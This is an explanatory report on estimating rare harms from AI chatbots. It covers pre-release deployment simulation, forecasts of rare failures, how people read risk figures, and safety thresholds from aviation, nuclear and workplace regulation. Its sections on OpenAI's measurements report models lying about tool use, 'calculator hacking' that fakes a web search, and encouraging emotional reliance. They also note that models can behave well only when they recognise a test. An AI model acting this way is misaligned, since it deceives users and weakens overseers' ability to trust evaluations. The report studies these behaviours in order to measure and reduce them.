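4. Have a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

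The production rates above come from 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. OpenAI tracked 20 behaviours in these same conversations. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as unsafe replies about self-harm, and the rest were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it recognises a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but about 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

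Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. When the imitating model had access to the original task record, the code and past tool responses, among other aids, a separate model did no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones.

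### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's hard prompts.

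The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

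The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, given that the rate had more than tripled. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than predicted. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, which is more worrying for users' safety.

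OpenAI traces the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. When it simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4, the largest errors remained, so a change in what users wrote can't have been the main cause. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but OpenAI has yet to show that it can do this for a future model.

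The simulation also failed its main preregistered test. Williams and colleagues had predicted that its forecasts would be better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the old rates were already good forecasts. On behaviours that had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases, but a developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much.

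Two details of the procedure weaken the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4, but replaced them in April 2026 after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so the new forecasts were blind, though not made entirely before the release. They also corrected two errors after seeing the results. The comparison with hard prompts still favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but they say it should no longer count as confirmatory.

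Finally, the same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of the harmful replies in each set, the forecast can match the rate measured later perfectly, even though both are half the true rate.

### The floor of 1 in 200,000

OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain how it chose this number, but the samples for three of the four models had about 200,000 conversations each. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 independent replies, and a 95% chance in about 600,000.

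At 1,170 messages per user a year, a behaviour just below the floor could still average almost 6 events per 1,000 user-years. For 800 million people who use ChatGPT all year, that would be about 4.7 million events. That many clumsy jokes would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if the model were encouraging suicide.

The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated a floor of about 2.9 per 100,000, almost six times the floor for known behaviours. They have little evidence for the assumption. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was a single, fairly common behaviour.

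To measure a rate ten times lower, an evaluation needs a sample ten times larger. OpenAI points out that a failure in 1 of 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. If 1 in 10 million *messages* led to a failure, ChatGPT's traffic of 18 billion messages a week would produce about 1,800 failures a week. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one in advance, a developer would have to generate and grade 30 million replies.

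### Privacy and the missing figure per user

Deployment Simulation grades one reply per conversation, and OpenAI removes account identifiers from the data first. The method as described therefore does not measure the share of users affected.

Removing identifiers protects people more than deleting names alone, because it stops a person's messages from being linked. A single message is often hard to trace to its writer, but a year of messages may mention a job, a small town and an illness, which together identify one person. A file that connects accounts with signs of suicidal thoughts would be a list of people in crisis, which a hacker could steal or a court could order the company to hand over.

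A developer could reduce these risks and still do the count. Phang and colleagues linked classifier results to accounts without anyone reading the conversations. A developer could also replace account names with random codes and delete the codes after the count. Someone inside the company could still misuse the linked data, so the developer should keep it only briefly and restrict access to it. The developer could also ask users for consent, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

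The study wouldn't have to be huge. If a problem affects 0.07% of users in a week, which is OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. At 22.5 messages each that week, the sample would contain about 97,000 messages, far fewer than the 700,000 conversations that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4. A precise estimate would need perhaps a hundred times as many affected users, but finding out whether a problem is concentrated in a few people would take much less work than grading everyone's messages. Following the 4,300 users for a year would involve about 5 million messages.

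Linking accounts would help more after a release than before it. The pre-release simulation stops after one reply because the user might have responded differently to the new model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates of how often replies go wrong. But an extra turn or two couldn't show whether a person comes to depend on the chatbot over several months.

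### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that produces a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and one that practically never does have different elicitation probabilities, although both would probably pass a test with one attempt each.

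Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. More queries will include worse ones, and Jones and colleagues found a pattern in how quickly the worst get worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

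Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen from 5 to 3, or to 60% of what it was. If the line holds, it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 1.8 for the worst query in 10,000 (a probability of about 1.6%) and 1.08 for the worst in 100,000 (about 8%). A model that looked safe with 1,000 queries would then have a serious weakness at 100,000.

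The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one answer, which can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce one.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes and models for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close.

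A factor of ten is a generous standard, since a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the true rate were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Even so, the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. But the method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. This matters because underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates.

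The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A developer can make this more plausible by testing on past conversations, but attackers change their queries when old ones stop working, and people find new uses for more capable models. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, except in one set of forecasts that went up to 5,000. Extrapolating from 900 queries to a week of ChatGPT's traffic would mean a factor of 20 million. They think the line could extend that far, but nobody has tested this.

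### Looking where failures are likely

A developer can also measure lower rates by testing risky inputs more often and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose that 1% of conversations look risky, and the developer takes half of its sample from them. Each failure in a risky conversation then gets a weight of 0.02 (1% divided by 50%), and each failure elsewhere gets a weight of 1.98 (99% divided by 50%). The weighted result still estimates the rate in ordinary traffic, but the sample contains many more failures. The weakness is that a single unexpected failure in the other 99% of conversations counts as much as 99 failures in the risky group. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach as a future addition to Deployment Simulation.

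*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a program gradually learns which inputs cause errors. It measured error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters the model's internal workings instead of the inputs. It collects harmful replies from the resulting unsafe version and reweights them by how likely the original model was to write them.

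*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into several more common steps. If each round keeps the worst tenth of a set of prompts and creates variations at least as bad for the next round, three rounds reach the worst 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long replies. But their prompts are strings of words generated from random numbers, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

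Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether a weakness exists rather than how often users encounter it. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about whether a failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The attack's success rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

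### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers, who can't sample a company's private conversations, can run Deployment Simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates in production.

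The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models that wrote the original replies didn't do this. WildChat was less reliable for choosing between two models. Williams and colleagues found that it correctly predicted which one would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

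By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 3 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate is just above this, at 3.7 per 100,000. An outsider with a sample of that size could therefore detect that such replies occur, but would need a much larger one to tell whether a new model's rate is higher or lower.

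The public data are also a poor substitute for conversations with agents. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became much worse.

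With public data, anyone can test different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and their ranking was almost identical on both tests. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Their check with a second judge doesn't rule this out, because that judge was also an OpenAI model. They had no production data from the other companies, so nobody knows whether the forecasts are as accurate for those companies' models as for OpenAI's.

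## How do readers judge the same risk in different units?

How a developer reports a measured risk affects how worried people are. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, using the risks of car crashes, floods and diseases. People usually judge a risk as more serious when the number they see is larger, even if it is larger only because it covers a longer period or more people.

### One car trip and a lifetime of driving

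Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts worked. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. Every safe trip without a belt also seemed to confirm that belts weren't worth the trouble. The paper estimated that 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At those rates, someone who made the average 800 car trips a year for 50 years, or 40,000 trips, would have about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

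Slovic and his colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. One group read the risks of driving per trip, and the other read the risks over 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the second group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

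The first group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the second that it was "quite important", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of these arguments. The groups were also small, so the 24-point gap in support for the law could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 44 points. Nobody checked whether the participants wore belts afterwards, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that good intentions would last through many more safe trips.

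An earlier experiment by the same team shows how easily people ignore small probabilities. Players in a farming game could buy insurance against five hazards, all with the same expected loss (the probability multiplied by the damage). 73% insured against a 25% chance of a small loss, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm. People can't worry about everything, so they disregard dangers that seem almost impossible, such as falling lifts. Readers may also disregard a risk of 1 in 10,000 messages, even if they send thousands of messages a year.

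### One year and several decades

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, asked people to rate the danger of floods. Those who read about a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than those who read about one year. Yadav, in *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*, a student project at an Indian university, repeated the experiments and listed the original averages next to the new ones. The first experiment asked how risky it would be to live in a certain place, on a scale from 1 to 10:

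| Information about the hazard | Keller and colleagues, 177 people | Yadav, 148 students |
|---|---|---|
| 1% probability each year | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Once every 100 years on average | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 33% probability within 40 years | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 55% probability within 80 years | 6.2 | 6.7 |

All four rows describe the same risk. The ratings for 40 and 80 years are almost equal, so a longer period doesn't always make a risk seem worse. "Once every 100 years" got a much higher rating than "1% each year", perhaps because people can picture a flood more easily than a percentage.

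In a second experiment with 1,558 people, Keller and colleagues compared 1% a year with 26% over 30 years. The gap was 0.7 to 0.8 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. In the smaller experiment, the gap between one year and 40 years was 2 points, or about one standard deviation. Yadav repeated the second experiment with only 122 students and also found a gap of about 2 points. The effect is probably real, but small experiments may exaggerate it.

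Rating the 30-year figure higher may be reasonable. Someone who buys a house usually lives there for many years, and few people can work out the total risk over that time from a yearly figure. In research on floods, one group severely underestimated such totals, while another moderately overestimated them. Those who underestimated them also took more risks when choosing insurance.

Stating a risk over a longer period affects people's choices as well as their ratings. In online experiments in the United States, people decided whether to insure a fictional house against floods, and a few received real money based on their choices. In one experiment with about 2,000 participants, those who read "26% over 30 years" were 15 percentage points more likely to buy insurance at the start than those who read "1% a year". This difference lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants learned after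 each round whether there had been a flood. Among people from flood-prone areas, who were already more likely to buy insurance, the difference was only about 6 points.

A lifetime figure would be less useful for a very rare AI harm. If a user's yearly risk were one in a million (an invented figure), the risk over 50 years would be about 1 in 20,000, which many readers would also ignore.

### Every day and every year

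A shorter period can also make a risk seem worse. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, gave students short texts about a health hazard. Some texts said that a significant number of people were affected "every day", and others said "every year". The students then rated their own risk from 0 to 100:

| Hazard | "Every day" | "Every year" |
|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis (46 students) | 22 | 5 |
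| Mobile phone radiation (64 students) | 68 | 26 |
| Heart disease (about 40 of 153 students) | 56 | 42 |

With "every year", students also more readily believed that the danger was to other people. They put their own risk of mononucleosis at 5 and the average student's at 21. With "every day", the ratings were 22 and 26. When the text about heart disease described people who avoided the illness, "every day" made the risk seem smaller instead. Chandran and Menon conclude that a daily event feels closer and easier to picture.

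Bonner and Newell (2008) also consider a simpler explanation in *How to make a risk seem riskier*. The texts gave no number of cases, and a "significant number" every day suggests far more people than one every year, so the students may have been right to see more danger.

Bonner and Newell therefore gave 48 students the numbers, for example that cancer kills 100 Australians every day or 36,500 every year. Each student rated 11 causes of death in one format and then, about a week later, in the other. On a scale from 0 to 25, the average rating was 14.5 for the yearly figures and 13.2 for the daily ones. The yearly figure seemed worse for all 11 causes, but by only 0.5 points for cancer, compared with 3.3 for car accidents.

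Thirty of the students gave higher average ratings to the yearly figures, and 18 to the daily ones. A writer who picks a format because it alarms the average reader may therefore reassure many others.

Writers can also combine a short period with a vivid comparison. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a popular article about seat belts, compares nearly 45,000 road deaths in a year to a full passenger jet crashing every day with no survivors. This makes the total easier to imagine, but it doesn't show drivers how likely they are to die in a crash.

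### Denominators and "1 in X"

Bonner and Newell's result is a case of denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the number of cases and pay too little attention to the size of the group they come from. They describe a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second risk is almost twice as high. In a 2006 study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, people accepted a treatment with up to a 37.1% risk of death when they read the number of deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they read the number per 1,000.

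A developer could therefore make the same rate look better or worse by changing only its units. GPT-5.4's rate of undesired responses about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 turns, which equals 0.0037% or 37 per million. If people react to these figures as they did in the experiments, 37 per million will probably sound worst.

Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people see more risk in a "1 in X" figure, such as 1 in 200, than in the same risk written as 5 in 1,000. Denominator neglect would have the opposite effect. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 and confirmed the effect of the "1 in X" format, but found it smaller than earlier results had suggested.

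Risks written as "1 in X" are also awkward to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to misread. In OpenAI's October 2025 figures, 1 in 670 weekly users showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 1 in 1,430 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates are easier to compare as about 15 and 7 users per 10,000.

### "Extremely rare" or "over a million"

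OpenAI described conversations that raise these safety concerns as "extremely rare", but many news outlets led with the number of people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025) appeared on the day OpenAI published its figures. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) followed a few days later. Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) printed "extremely rare" directly below its headline.

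The figures don't contradict each other, because 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people. But OpenAI's phrase describes conversations, while the headlines give numbers of people. The phrase would be hard to defend if it described users. In a European medicine leaflet, a side effect in 0.15% of patients would be "uncommon", and one in 0.07% would be "rare". Both are too frequent for the lowest category, "very rare". The leaflets have no comparable scale for conversations.

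The headlines gave the right number but sometimes misstated what it counted, and a different unit would not have prevented those mistakes. V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* said the conversations indicated that people "are planning to take their own lives", although OpenAI had written of *potential* planning or intent. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania.

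Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticised the company in *The New York Times* for also leaving out figures from earlier months, without which readers couldn't tell whether the problem was getting better or worse. Those figures would have been most useful as shares of users, because totals also rise as the product gains users. With the 1.2 billion weekly users of autumn 2026, the same 0.15% would be 1.8 million people.

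### How common are these conditions anyway?

The headlines also don't show whether 1.2 million is surprising. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.7 million American adults, or about 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. That percentage seems to be about nine times ChatGPT's 0.15%, but it covers a year, while ChatGPT's covers a week.

To compare them, one needs to know how long people go on planning. Suppose that each person has one such period in a year. The earlier formula for converting a weekly share into a yearly one can then be used in reverse:

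| Length of one period of planning | Share of adults expected to be planning in any week |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.03% |
| 6 weeks | 0.15% |
| 13 weeks | 0.28% |

Depending on the length, ChatGPT's 0.15% could be five times the rate among American adults, equal to it, or about half of it. The populations also differ, since ChatGPT has users all over the world, including teenagers. OpenAI's figure leaves out people who never mention their plans to the chatbot, while false alarms raise it.

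The comparison is no easier for psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. At that rate, 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with schizophrenia, almost five times the 560,000 ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week, and mania usually has causes other than schizophrenia, so the lower figure for ChatGPT doesn't show that its users are healthier than other people.

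Even a good comparison wouldn't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. The 1.2 million people would still matter if the rate of distress were ordinary, because a bad reply to any of them could do harm.

### Do several units help or confuse?

Slovic and colleagues thought that drivers and safety officials both had a point. A seat belt is almost certain to make no difference on any one trip, but wider use across a country is certain to save many lives. OpenAI and the headline writers disagreed in a similar way. "Extremely rare" fairly describes how seldom a conversation raises these concerns, but it could make a problem involving over a million people look negligible. The total can alarm a parent, but it doesn't measure their own child's risk.

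Publishing both figures makes it harder for a company to choose only the reassuring one. It also spares readers a calculation that many would get wrong. But the experiments provide only limited evidence about how people react to two figures at once.

Participants in the seat-belt experiment eventually saw both versions, and 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. In one of the flood insurance experiments, a group read the one-year and 30-year risks together. Over all rounds, they bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than people who read only the yearly figure, and about 2 points less often than those who read only the 30-year figure. Adding the yearly figure therefore seems to weaken the effect of the 30-year figure without cancelling it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so these differences need confirmation. Buying more insurance also doesn't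 prove that someone understood the risk better.

Different units may confuse readers. Bonner and Newell warn that when a statistic combines a number with a period, some readers may focus on the number and others on the period. OpenAI's two percentages on suicide were even harder to combine correctly, because readers could easily assume that both used the same definition.

Readers are less likely to be confused by two units if both describe the same event over the same period. A developer could write that 15 of every 10,000 users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It could add the share from a year earlier, measured the same way. Readers would then see how common the signs are, how many people show them, and whether the share has risen.

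None of the experiments above concerned AI, and people may react differently to chatbots than to floods or car crashes, which they have known about all their lives. A developer could test this by showing randomly chosen groups the percentage, the total or both. It should measure understanding as well as worry, because a format that frightens people without helping them understand the risk isn't a good way to inform them. To test understanding, it could ask whether each user's risk changes if the number of users doubles and the share with signs of distress stays the same.

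## Which thresholds and metrics can an evaluation report use?

To judge whether a system is safe enough, a report needs to compare the measured rate of harm with a threshold, the level above which a developer or regulator has to act. Thresholds exist for chatbots, factories, reactors and aircraft, but they use different units, and only some are based on the number of people hurt.

### Grades for replies to test prompts

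MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks with companies and universities, grades chatbots by the share of their replies that break its rules. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which uses 12,000 single prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime or self-harm. A group of language models labels every reply. The top grade allows violations in at most 12 of the 12,000 replies. The systems MLCommons tested when it set this standard fell well short of it.

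The other four grades are relative to a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
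| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

A relative grade can change while the model stays the same. To use invented numbers, a system with 1% violations would be "Good" against a reference of 1.2%, but only "Fair" if the reference improved to 0.6%. Relative grades may suit a buyer who wants to compare products, but they don't limit how much harm a product may do.

The 0.1% threshold for "Excellent" is fixed, but it is hard to measure whether a system meets it. MLCommons designed its grader to miss as few violations as possible, so the grader raises many false alarms. These partly cancel out in the relative grades, because the reference score contains them too, but not for "Excellent". If the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of good replies (also an invented figure), even a perfect system would usually miss the top grade. MLCommons also grades each kind of hazard separately, on a small sample.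 By the rule of three, a system that passes all 1,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.3%.

A system graded "Excellent" could still hurt people. MLCommons states that it didn't develop its list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. Its rules for medical advice check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a wrong dose with a disclaimer would pass. The test doesn't include long conversations or expert attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) collects weaknesses like these that could give people a false sense of safety, starting with those MLCommons's developers found in an earlier version of the test.

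### Limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on a person's annual risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of wider society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

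HSE chose 1 in a million partly because it is tiny compared with the overall risk of dying, which it puts at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, even British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had one death per 13,000 workers, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

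The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets its safety goals relative to other dangers. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes from MIT, converts the two goals into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. A similar goal for chatbots and suicide would be strict. If 10 in 100,000 people died by suicide each year (a round number for illustration), the goal would allow at most one extra death per 10 million users per year.

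Deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to count, so nuclear engineers also estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. NRC (2000) records that the agency's safety advisers wanted to make a limit on this frequency a fundamental goal, set at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that exactly met this goal would have one damaged core per century on average. Engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage without knowing how many people live nearby, but to estimate the risk of death they still need to know how likely core damage is to kill someone.

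A limit on the frequency of large releases of radioactive material would apply to an event one step closer to the harm. NRC (1998) describes a proposed guideline of one such release per million reactor-years, which the agency's staff found unworkable. The NRC also told its staff to state in its policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

### Capability levels and the EU's Code of Practice

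AI developers' own frameworks for their most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead of rates. One such threshold is the point at which a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs more safeguards before the developer may release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind by 2024.

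In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare these frameworks with the limits used in other industries. They point out that a capability is easier to test than a risk but is only a rough guide to risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

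Under one proposal, a developer would first decide how much risk is too much. It might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. It would then trace the paths from capabilities to harm and work out which capability would push the risk over that limit. Release decisions would still depend mainly on capability tests.

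A risk threshold lets a developer compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Setting one also makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that the results are acceptable, whatever they are. The main objection is again that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and her colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have separate assessors each judge one step on the path to harm. They conclude that for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them.

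Their caution makes most sense for catastrophes. Undesired responses about self-harm happen every day, and developers can count them, so developers could use a threshold for such responses more directly in decisions now.

The European Commission has since taken a similar approach in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code agree to define risk levels in terms of capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. They also agree to leave a safety margin and to release a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable.

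Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each such risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance over current practice and describes it as quantifying both. But the Code lets developers express the estimate in words, and its examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely". It doesn't require a rate per message or per user-year. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Those samples can show what a test was like, but they are far too few to estimate a rate.

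| Threshold | What it counts | Unit of exposure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, "Excellent" | Undesired responses | Replies to test prompts | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | Deaths | One person for one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | Deaths | One person for one year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| NRC, early deaths | Deaths | One neighbour for one year | 1 in 2,000,000 |
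| Core damage, as proposed to the NRC | Damaged reactor cores | One reactor for one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US aviation, cited by Koessler and colleagues | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | One flight-hour | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Capability levels of AI developers | Dangerous abilities of a model | None | Reached or not reached |

The levels can't be ranked by strictness from their numbers alone. AILuminate's 1 in 1,000 is the highest rate, but it applies to bad replies on a test full of dangerous requests, and most of those replies would hurt nobody.

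### Converting a death limit into a rate per message

Suppose, as an illustration, that a regulator applies HSE's "broadly acceptable" level to a chatbot and allows one death per million user-years. Only deaths that the chatbot causes count. At 1,170 interactions a year, the limit per interaction is

1 / (1,000,000 × 1,170) ≈ 8.5 deaths per 10 billion interactions

By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 3.5 billion interactions without a death. ChatGPT handled that many in about a day and a half in 2025, but the developer would also have to learn what happened to the people who sent the messages. That many interactions corresponds to a year of use by 3 million people. At HSE's average annual risk of death of 1 in 100, about 30,000 of them would die of all causes, and someone would have to establish that the chatbot caused none of those deaths.

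A developer can measure undesired responses far more easily. If q is the probability that an undesired response causes a death, then

highest acceptable rate of undesired responses = death limit per interaction / q

If one undesired response in 100,000 caused a death (an invented figure), the limit would allow about 8.5 undesired responses per 100,000 interactions. A million people would then receive about 100,000 undesired responses in a year, one of which would cause a death. To show that the rate is below this limit, a developer would need only about 35,000 independent interactions with no undesired responses, or more interactions if any occurred.

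Nuclear regulation uses a similar step. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years, the goal of limiting an average neighbour's risk of early death to 1 in 2 million a year is met only if that neighbour's risk of dying soon after such an accident is at most 1 in 200.

The conversion makes the limit measurable, but the result depends entirely on q:

| Assumed probability that an undesired response causes a death | Undesired responses allowed per 100,000 interactions | Interactions without one needed to show this |
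|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 85 | 3,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.5 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.85 | 350,000 |
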